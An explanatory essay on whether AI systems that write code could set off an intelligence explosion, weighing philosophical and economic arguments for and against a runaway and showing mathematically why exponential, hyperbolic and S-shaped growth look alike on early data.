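# Could code-writing AI set off an intelligence explosion? The case for a runaway and the case for an S-curve

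## What an intelligence explosion is and why code-writing AI revived the idea

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress that AI itself causes, so that years of advances arrive within months or less. A mathematician described the idea six decades ago, and for most of the time since, it was a thought experiment about machines that nobody knew how to build. As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading companies that develop them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share is above 90% at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI systems that help write their successors look much like the start of an intelligence explosion, but people inside and outside the companies disagree about whether they are.

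Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, conclude from evidence they call preliminary that automating AI research and development could trigger one. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper focuses on a software intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code alone, with no increase in the stock of chips. A company can use a software improvement in its own research almost at once, whereas factories usually take years to produce a better chip. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. He expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden leap to superintelligence any time soon.

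### Good's machine and its later names

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

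The passage gives no rate. A machine designing a better one leads to an explosion only if the step repeats, with each system building a more capable successor, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute the word "unquestionably". They argue that even with repetition, the explosion may not happen if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if a shortage of something other than intelligence holds the work up.

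History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* treats Good's 1965 paper as the source of the idea people later called the singularity. In mathematics, where the word comes from, a quantity has a singularity at a certain date if it passes every finite level before that date, so its curve turns vertical. Futurists borrowed the term for various turning points in the history of technology, and science fiction, including Vernor Vinge's novels, made it familiar. In this looser use, the term no longer implies that anything becomes infinite.

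The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is newer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, popularised it from 2001 and may have coined it, according to Cunningham and colleagues. He also wrote of a "seed AI", a first system whose ability to improve itself would set off all later improvements, as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The idea had reached company policy by 2023, when OpenAI's framework for judging the risks of new models warned of a system that improves itself and so becomes better at improving itself further. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes the passage. In mid-2026 the phrase spread rapidly on social media, and *RSI Is the New AGI* attributes this to a single company report, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, on AI-written code and where it might lead.

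The phrase is popular but has no single meaning. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some people use it for any feedback from AI to the improvement of AI, some only for feedback strong enough to make progress faster than exponential, and others for AI development with no humans involved. In the loosest sense, it describes little that is new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The phrase is most useful as a name for the loop, whatever its speed, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build their own successors.

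### The chain from code to runaway

The current version of Good's argument starts from a less capable machine, an AI that writes code. Companies build AI systems with code. According to the argument, better coders will therefore build better AI, which will code better still, and progress will run away. Each step needs a premise that this short version leaves out.

The best-established part of the argument is that AI writes code. But the code also has to work inside large, untidy systems, and people have to be able to rely on it without redoing the work. Line counts are a poor measure of this. Anthropic warns that its own counts measure quantity rather than quality and "almost certainly" overstate the productivity gain.

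Companies do build AI with code, but the code's role is to run the training, which adjusts the billions of numbers that hold a language model's abilities. Improving the code without changing the training method produces the same model, perhaps sooner and at lower cost. A better model requires a better method, better data or more computing power. The argument therefore assumes that writing code is a large enough part of AI research that speeding it up would speed up the research as a whole. It depends on this premise more than on any other.

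The next step, from better coders to better AI, depends on whether code that is easy to produce leads to discoveries. Clark (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research* that it mostly will. A few ideas have changed the field fundamentally, such as the transformer, the design underlying today's language models. Between those ideas, progress has come from enlarging a system that works, seeing what breaks, repairing it, and enlarging it again. An AI without much originality could carry on that routine. Clark leaves open how much research, as opposed to engineering, AI can take over. The routine also requires more computing power each time, and better programmers alone don't supply it.

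A better AI can speed up the next round of improvement only if it is better at AI research. A new model might be much better at medicine and no better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues consider the reverse, in which systems become very good at tests of AI research but hardly more useful in general. Salvaggio argues that coding suits present training methods because a computer can check automatically whether a program passes its tests, but that skill at such checkable tasks need not bring skill at deciding what to try next.

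Even if every earlier step in the argument holds, progress may not run away, because a feedback loop can die down. For a runaway, each round must add enough research ability to outweigh the growing difficulty of making new discoveries. Economists express this balance as the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues list the obstacles as diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and work that takes time, such as training runs of three months or more. They still think a runaway is possible. Older technologies also had feedback loops, since better chips run better tools for designing chips. But people kept doing most of the work, whereas AI could take over a growing share of it.

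They also argue that if there were a tenth as many AI researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast, progress would probably slow dramatically, so a vast increase in research labour ought to speed it up. It ought to, but the effects are not symmetrical. A restaurant with ten cooks would be in serious trouble if it lost nine of them, but it would gain much less from hiring ninety more, because they would all have to share the same stoves.

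### Where code enters the making of a model

Building a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, takes many steps, and some involve much more coding than others. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mixture of training data would make a model better at long chains of reasoning. The researcher can come up with this idea and choose it over twenty others without writing any code. But to test it, somebody has to write a program that assembles the new mixture, change the training software to accept it, and find out why the first attempt crashes. Code-writing AI helps most with this testing work.

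Next the team runs the experiment, typically by training small models with and without the change. How long this takes depends on the chips. Software can watch for failures and restart a stalled job, but the team still has to wait for the training to finish. Short programs then graph the results. Judging whether a small gain is real, and whether it will survive in a model a hundred times the size, takes research taste, which is skill in choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust.

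Changes that pass go into a full-scale training run, which needs a lot of code beforehand and a lot of computing throughout. The company then tests what the finished model can do and how safely it behaves. AI can write the tests and summarise the answers. Finally, the company decides whether to pay for the next large run, whether to release the model and which line of research to drop. Pistillo and colleagues treat carrying out the work, reviewing it and deciding about it as separate functions that companies hand over to AI at different speeds. The handover has gone furthest in carrying out the work and least far in decision-making, where people still set the broad direction and approve the most consequential steps.

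Some evidence on how researchers spend their time supports the argument from code. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, interviewed AI researchers in 2024. They described forming hypotheses and planning as vital but taking relatively little of a project's time, while coding and debugging were about as important and took longer. AI that writes code is therefore taking on one of researchers' most time-consuming tasks. However, the interviews predate today's coding agents, and projects also include time spent waiting for experiments, when there is almost no coding to speed up.

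### Amdahl's law

Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computing, the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process depends on how much of the total time that part took. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with three (30%) spent coding and seven spent waiting for experiments, reading results and deciding what to do next. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would still take seven weeks, so it would go 10 ÷ 7, or about 1.43, times as fast. No further improvement in coding could raise that figure.

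In general, if a share *f* of the time goes *s* times as fast, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*).

When *f* is 0.3, making coding ten times as fast speeds up research by a factor of 1.37, close to the most that faster coding alone could achieve. A company can therefore report enormous gains in writing code and modest gains in research without contradiction.

The same formula also gives some support to those who expect a runaway. If AI makes 90% of the work instantaneous, the whole goes ten times as fast, and at 95% it goes twenty times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues observe that each further stage of automation therefore yields a larger speedup than the one before, which gives competing companies a growing reason to remove the remaining human steps. At Anthropic, one of those steps, human code review, has already become the new bottleneck as the volume of code has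 grown.

The figure of 1.43 compares the same project before and after, but researchers who can get code with almost no effort may choose different projects. They might build a cheap simulation before booking expensive chips, or a tool they never had time to make. Anthropic's staff report doing work of this kind that they would not otherwise have done. That could push the gain above 1.43. Checking the AI's code lowers the gain, because it adds to the seven weeks.

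Amdahl's law also does not include a feedback loop. It gives the size of a single speed-up for a given degree of automation, not whether the faster research soon produces a model that automates more.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

"AI is speeding up AI research" can describe at least four different futures. Suppose the quality of AI software has been doubling every twelve months, and AI then takes over much of the research. The invented figures below show how many months each successive doubling takes, ignoring the effects of new staff and chips.

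| Outcome | Months per doubling | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| One-off speed-up | 12, 6, 12, 12, 12 … | Progress gains six months, then resumes its old pace |
| Steady faster growth | 12, 8, 8, 8, 8 … | Growth stays exponential, at a higher rate |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 … | Growth keeps getting faster, with no final date |
| Singular growth | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 … | The doublings become infinite in number before month 24 |

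A good new tool might bring a one-off speed-up by clearing a backlog of easy improvements, after which the remaining ones would come as slowly as before. Steady faster growth would be a bigger change, and a very big one over a decade, but the pace would level off.

Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training chips. This condition matters because AI companies are rapidly adding chips, which speed up progress with or without a feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that progress can be rapid without self-amplification, and that a system can enter a self-amplifying regime before any acceleration shows, so one very fast year is weak evidence either way.

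Singular growth is the most extreme of the four cases and the only one that fits the strict meaning of "singularity". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* retells a simple model of it that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, gave in 1985. In the model, computers start out doubling in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers does the research behind each doubling. After one doubling the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite by the end of the fourth year. For this to happen in reality, the time each round of the loop takes would have to shrink towards zero. Self-sustaining acceleration doesn't require this. Its doublings in the table take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and the sum of that series has no upper limit, so growth keeps accelerating without ever becoming infinite.

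Part of the public disagreement arises because people use "intelligence explosion" for different rows of this table. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. More commonly, it means years of progress within months, so a large enough one-off burst would qualify. Two people can therefore expect the same curve and disagree about whether it is an explosion.

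Any of the four can also end in a plateau. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the strength of a feedback loop can change, so an acceleration that sustains itself this year may not last. Many processes that begin exponentially turn out to follow a sigmoid, or S-curve, in which growth slows after a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* extends this idea to models of faster-than-exponential growth, which could match events closely for a time and then fail as some limit came near. People who work with equations that reach infinity generally expect real growth to depart from the equations before that point.

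AI progress can therefore be both an explosion and a sigmoid, since "explosion" describes how steep part of the curve is and "sigmoid" describes how the curve ends. Progress would follow an S-curve if it levelled off at twice today's abilities, or if it rose a millionfold in two years and then stopped, but only the second case would resemble what Good had in mind.

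## Arguments from principle about whether intelligence compounds

Good's argument uses no facts about any actual machine, so philosophers could take it apart long before there was data to test it. In full, it has five premises:

1. People will build a machine more intelligent than any person.
2. Designing machines takes intelligence, so this machine will be better at it than people are.
3. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than any that people could design, itself included.
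4. Each successor can do the same, and does.
5. The gains from one machine to the next do not shrink so fast that they add up to little.

If all five hold, the series of machines far surpasses human intelligence. In his passage, Good covers the first three and assumes the other two.

The fifth is easy to overlook. Suppose one machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the next is 5% more intelligent than that, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on its maker, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers. If each machine is instead 10% more intelligent than its maker, the 49th is about a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. In an intermediate case, the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the generation). Intelligence then has no ceiling, but it takes about 600 generations to double.

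*The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), by the philosopher David Chalmers, retells a schoolteacher's joke that shows why the premise can't be assumed. At a discussion in Berkeley, the teacher defined a superteacher as one who surpasses all existing teachers. Because teachers also train teachers, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers says this might fail because a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because human brains limit how far the series can go. Anyone who believes Good's version has to explain why designing machines is different.

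### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

*The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) gave the argument its standard philosophical form. Chalmers expects human-level AI within centuries, and AI that surpasses the most intelligent person within decades after that. Within further decades, he expects AI as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. He allows for exceptions, such as disasters or a decision not to build the next system, and thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of will.

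Getting from human-level AI to somewhat more intelligent AI requires a method of creating intelligence that people can improve. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not create higher intelligence, whereas people can nearly always improve a learning algorithm. The further step to far higher intelligence depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He names three ways it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit not far above ours, returns might diminish as in the series that stops at 21%, or intelligence might have little to do with skill at design. The thesis implies no timescale, and Chalmers gets a rapid explosion only by also assuming that the machines would run on much faster hardware than brains.

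A percentage gain in intelligence also requires a scale, and Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore offers a version that does not rely on the concept of intelligence. It requires an ability that helps systems build other systems with more of that ability, and gains in that ability must come with gains in others. In his example, AI systems that are good at programming might write systems that are better at it, and general reasoning might improve too. If general reasoning did not improve, the explosion would be confined to programming.

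Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with one example. He suggests that Alan Turing was only a little better at design than an average person, but Turing's designs led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults with this example. It samples a single moment, the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, although some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to do his work. Restating the argument in terms of design ability doesn't help, because Turing's machines could not design anything and his own design ability was well above average. Thorstad is right, and although the thesis may be true, the Turing example gives almost no reason to believe it.

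### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the question as one about returns on investment. An AI can use its intelligence to develop better algorithms or acquire more hardware, which in turn make it more intelligent. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how much intelligence each round of investment adds.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks built in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms while others escape. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one in the next round, and dies away if it leads to less than one. Enrico Fermi's pile reached 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late,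 from the decay of fission products. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately, the same factor would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. The return on each round determines whether the reaction grows, and the delay between rounds largely determines how fast. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, but an AI loop with slow steps, such as long training runs, would have the same two quantities to measure.

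For AI he describes three cases. In the "fizzle", each unit of ability takes ten times as much thinking as the one before. A thousand units of work then produce three units of ability, and reinvesting those three raises the total to 3.001. In the "combustion", AI behaves like the world economy, which reinvests its output and grows at a fairly steady exponential rate. In the explosion, returns are far above what is needed to sustain growth, and each round of reinvestment is short.

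Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, mainly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, or require a brain a hundred times the size. He reasons that if blind selection could make steady gains, designers who grow more capable as they work should make accelerating ones. The fossils are evidence against a fizzle, but they show little beyond that, because nobody can plot the intelligence of extinct species on a scale. Yudkowsky himself also says that the difficulties facing evolution and engineers almost certainly follow different curves.

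Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, turned a similar idea into a ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into design, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Suppose an AI does its own design work, so that each doubling of its intelligence doubles the optimisation power. If recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also doubles each time, the two cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance halves each time, the rate of gain quadruples and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. In Bostrom's model of this last case, according to Thorstad, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

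Bostrom expects recalcitrance to fall, and his reason is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. If roughly constant effort produced each doubling, the same effort was yielding ever larger gains. Thorstad points out that effort was not constant, since semiconductor research grew about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that computing power is not intelligence.

The correction about effort is weaker than it looks, because Bostrom's ratio counts units rather than doublings. Doubling every two years over that period multiplies the number of transistors on a chip about three million times. If the yearly gain grew by that much on eighteen times the effort, then each added transistor took far less effort than before, even though each doubling took more. The other correction is more serious. Nobody has shown that a chip with twice the transistors makes a machine twice as intelligent,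 and without that step we can't infer anything about the recalcitrance of intelligence from Moore's law.

Bostrom also suggests that people could quickly streamline the first computer copy of a brain, that an AI could absorb a great library, and that more hardware would help. Thorstad finds these suggestions plausible but sees no reason why such gains should continue for long, since they would fit a one-off speed-up just as well. Bostrom's remaining suggestions are that a single software insight could be decisive, and that an AI could shift to general reasoning, which it then applies to itself. These seem to Thorstad to restate the hope for an intelligence explosion without adding evidence.

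### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad's own case against an explosion begins with the growth needed to reach intelligence orders of magnitude above the human level. At 2% a year, a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes twenty. He argues that anything faster would be extraordinary and would have to last, although rapid growth often slows. He wants many excellent reasons before giving such a claim much credence. A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses his paper, replies that world economic growth has itself sped up over the long run, so more acceleration would continue an old pattern. But a pattern in economic history is weak evidence about what software will do in a few months. A better reply is that ten years of progress in one year would be an intelligence explosion, and it requires neither a thousandfold rise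 nor endless growth. Thorstad's demand for evidence is fair against Chalmers's highest level and Bostrom's 18 months, but much less forceful against a burst of that size.

Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the careless fish are caught first. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI won't help, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

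The same commenter rightly replies that progress can accelerate while every gain gets harder, as long as research capacity grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling of an AI's research ability makes it work twice as fast, but needs one and a half times as much work as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 9, just under 7 and about 5. If each doubling instead needs three times as much work as the last, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, so although Thorstad is right that the difficulty will rise, that alone doesn't show which case to expect.

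Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in effect appeals to Amdahl's law: if a tenth of the work stays at its old speed, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Mines, chip factories and power stations will not all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Yudkowsky's general answer is that an intelligent agent looks for ways around an obstacle, unlike the uranium in a reactor, which cannot push out a control rod. Sometimes the agent will find one, but nobody can say in advance which shortages it will get around. If even one necessary step cannot be sped up, acceleration cannot sustain itself. Still, research at ten times its old pace would cover a decade's work in a year, so a bottleneck affecting a tenth of the work would limit an explosion without preventing it.

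No one in this debate denies that physical limits exist. Thorstad points to the obstacles facing Moore's law, which include transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, overheating chips and factories that cost billions. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, adds limits on data and on how far anyone can predict the world. It concludes that AI will probably level off near the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers everything people know.

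Physical limits exclude singular growth in the strict sense, but they don't place the ceiling near human ability. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite intelligence, but he would find it surprising if evolution had stopped close to the best possible mind. A commenter on the essay notes that neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second and that a human head has to fit through the birth canal, and neither limit applies to a computer. Chalmers argues that even with no better algorithms than the brain's, speed and numbers could produce a system that did in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years. The essay does explain that programs learned Go so well because they could practise in an exact simulation, which most of the world does not offer. Code is more like Go in this respect, since a computer can run a program and check the result.

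Thorstad's last objection is that more computing power has brought less than proportional gains. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has come with roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, noted in a 2018 blog post that chess programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in nearly a straight line for over thirty years while computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, it argued, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than a straight line.

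But whether the line is straight depends on the scale. Each additional 100 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about 1.8, so a steady climb in rating is exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers raised the same difficulty about scales. For a feedback loop, the useful scale is how much faster AI research goes, which neither Elo ratings nor transistor counts measure. Better algorithms can also improve performance without more computing power. Yudkowsky compares IBM's Deep Blue with a later program, Deep Rybka 3, which was rated about 500 points higher on roughly a fifth of the computing power. Thorstad's objection is a good one against anyone who, like Bostrom, infers the growth of intelligence from the growth of chips, but it leaves open what happens when the researchers writing the algorithms are themselves software.

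### The case for gradual progress

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that intelligence can compound without doing so suddenly or inside one machine. He made this case in a debate with Yudkowsky that began in late 2008 and that Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sotala later gathered into a book. He thinks progress comes from many small innovations by many actors who build on one another's work, so a single AI that improves itself is unlikely to outrun everybody else. Gradual progress could still be fast. Hanson has predicted that, with machine intelligence, the world economy could double in somewhere between a month and a year. His argument is more about who would lead than about how fast overall progress would be, and it is weaker if a handful of companies run most of the AI systems that do research.

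Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for a continuous take-off in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. Before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is merely good at it, and people will put it to use. The world would then speed up in stages, with each new system entering an economy that slightly weaker ones had already changed. This is a strong reason to expect warning signs, but it does not guarantee much time to act on them, because a process that changes smoothly can still cross a threshold. For example, when Fermi's team drew out their reactor's last control rod a few inches at a time, the neutron count rose and levelled off at each stage until it eventually kept climbing.

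Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models in the newsletter Interconnects, thinks friction will prevent a runaway. In *Lossy self-improvement*, from March 2026, he lists the assumptions behind the runaway case: that the loop is closed, that each model brings bigger improvements than the last, and that nothing is lost along the way. He expects losses everywhere, and progress that looks more linear than exponential in hindsight. His argument draws on what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake, the idea that further progress gets harder as people understand more about intelligence.

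Lambert's examples come from building models. AI agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful, and the best researchers have to balance many measures at once. He estimates that the last 1% to 3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training. Adding agents also has diminishing returns. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four, and some can manage thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Similar models also tend to propose similar ideas. And people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing.

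Some of this had changed by September, when Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, described thousands of agents working at once, and fairly productively, inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Salvaggio reports that in November METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two. That is faster than linear improvement, although a loop with heavy losses could also produce it. Losses alone don't prevent compounding. Neutrons escaped from Fermi's pile throughout, and its multiplication factor still reached 1.0006. To stop the loop from compounding, Lambert's frictions would have to grow as fast as the models' abilities. His examples show that the frictions are real, but not how fast they grow.

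Chalmers wrote in 2012 that the prospects for a full explosion may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its curve of returns and state which historical facts would refute it. Reasoning alone can establish that a runaway depends on how quickly difficulty rises compared with research ability, on whether some step doesn't speed up, and on how far away the ceiling is, but it can't supply the numbers. In the doubling example, a runaway and a fade-out differed only in whether each doubling took one and a half or three times as much work as the last, and analyzing the concept of intelligence won't yield that number.

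## Exponential, runaway and S-shaped growth, and why they look alike from inside

That number also determines the shape of the curve. A single equation covers the runaway, the fade-out and the steady case between them:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here *A* is a measure of how good AI is, dA/dt is how fast *A* is rising, *k* is a constant that scales that speed, and *p* is the growth exponent, which determines how strongly the speed depends on the current level of *A*. When *A* doubles, the speed rises by a factor of about 1.4 if *p* is ½, doubles if *p* is 1, and quadruples if *p* is 2.

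The curves in this table all start at 1 and at the same speed, with *k* set to 0.693 so that the exponential doubles once a year.

| Exponent *p* | Curve | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line | 1.7 | 4.5 | 7.9 | Twice the last |
| ½ | Parabola | 1.8 | 7.5 | 20 | 1.41 times the last |
| 1 | Exponential | 2 | 32 | 1,024 | Same as the last |
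| 1.1 | Hyperbola | 2.05 | 70 | 135,000 | 0.93 times the last |
| 2 | Hyperbola | 3.3 | Infinite at 1.4 years | – | Half the last |

People who say progress has "gone parabolic" usually mean that it is shooting upwards. A true parabola grows with the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth because each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before.

If the exponent *p* is above 1, growth follows a hyperbola and reaches infinity at a finite date. In the earlier example of a runaway, the doublings took 12, 9, just under 7 and about 5 months. Each takes three quarters as long as the last, which corresponds to a *p* of about 1.4. Infinitely many such doublings would take only 48 months in total, so growth that looks only brisk at first would reach infinity at the end of the fourth year. In the fade-out, with doublings of 12, 18 and 27 months, *p* is about 0.4 and growth is a little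 slower than a parabola.

A curve that starts at 1 reaches infinity at time 1 ÷ (*k*(*p* − 1)). *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives a general version of this formula, which gives the latest possible date for anything that grows at least this fast. With the table's value of *k*, the curve reaches infinity in 14 years if the exponent is 1.1, in 144 years if it is 1.01, and never if it is exactly 1, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.01 from 1.

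As the runaway example shows, *p* can be above 1 even though ideas get harder to find, and Toby Ord of Oxford University explains how in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Many recent models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, the growing difficulty of finding ideas keeps *p* below 1 if the number of researchers stays the same. But if software does the research, each gain in its efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and their extra labour raises *p*, possibly past 1.

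### A hyperbola whose date has passed

In a famous case from 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola very well to data on the human population. Their paper, *Doomsday*, calculated that the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they used 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958, and the best fit had an exponent of about 2. The date has now passed, and roughly eight billion people are alive.

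Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite and used the equation to get attention. But the feedback behind the equation was plausible. More people produced more technology, which could support more people. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, explains that the equation failed because population growth slowed in the 1960s, which broke this loop. He adds that AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers.

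The equation's failure took a long time to show. Willms points out that in 1994, some three decades after growth had begun to slow, the population was still larger than the equation predicted. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the equation still worked.

A hyperbola can also easily fit data that isn't hyperbolic. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a tongue-in-cheek post from February 2026, fits hyperbolas to five measures connected with AI. A hyperbola that goes to infinity at a very distant date is almost straight over the observed years, so it can fit a linear trend as well as a straight line does. For four of the measures, the best-fitting date moved to the furthest one the search allowed. Only the number of papers about "emergence" gave a particular date.

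### Inside an S-curve

The logistic equation, which describes the most common kind of sigmoid, adds a brake to the exponential:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

*K* is the ceiling. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the relative growth rate, *k*(1 − *A*/*K*), which is the growth per year as a share of the level already reached. When *A* is at 1% of the ceiling, this rate is 99% of *k*. It is half of *k* when *A* is halfway to the ceiling, and zero at the ceiling. The relative rate falls from the start, but at first the drop is too small for anyone to notice.

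Suppose a measure of AI starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. The next table compares an exponential with two S-curves that have ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| 7 | 128 | 113.6 | 126.4 |
| 9 | 512 | 339 | 487 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

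The sigmoid with the lower ceiling is 3% below the exponential after five years, 11% below after seven, and a third below after nine. Its midpoint comes just before the end of year ten, and until then its yearly gains keep growing, reaching 135 points in the ninth year and 167 in the tenth. Progress therefore feels fastest at the midpoint, when the relative growth rate has already fallen by half.

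If each measurement could be wrong by 10% in either direction, which would be good accuracy for a measure of AI ability, no single reading before year seven could distinguish the sigmoid from the exponential. Combining several readings is of limited help, because nobody knows the original growth rate exactly. An exponential that grows by a factor of 1.989 a year, instead of 2, stays within 1% of every yearly value of the sigmoid from the start to year five. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* shows algebraically that, on early data, a logistic curve differs from an exponential only by a tiny shift in the growth rate.

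Measuring the growth rate directly doesn't solve the problem either, because an error of a few percentage points can change the forecast from an imminent plateau to endless growth. In year five the true rate is 97% of the original. A forecaster who measures it correctly and knows the curve is logistic can work out that the ceiling is about 1,000. A measurement of 92% would give a ceiling of about 390, and a measurement of 100% or more would give no ceiling.

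### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

A parabola can fit the early part of the sigmoid too. Between year three and year five, the measure on the sigmoid with the ceiling of 1,000 roughly quadruples. If it is read every half year over that period, the best-fitting parabola passes within about 2% of all five readings, and the best-fitting exponential within 0.3%. By year ten, however, the parabola reaches about 220, the sigmoid 506 and the exponential about 940. By year fifteen, the parabola is at roughly 590, the sigmoid at roughly 970 and the exponential at roughly 28,000.

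Over a short enough stretch, a parabola fits any smooth curve well because it can match the curve's height, its slope and how sharply it bends. Someone partway along a sigmoid, an exponential or a hyperbola can therefore correctly report that progress looks parabolic, but this gives almost no information about what comes next.

Three perfect measurements would be enough to calculate the ceiling if the curve were guaranteed to be logistic. Forecasters have neither perfect measurements nor that guarantee. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that the missing guarantee is the deeper problem. It describes a family of S-curves that are purely exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from the early part could not distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5, because the two curves are identical there.

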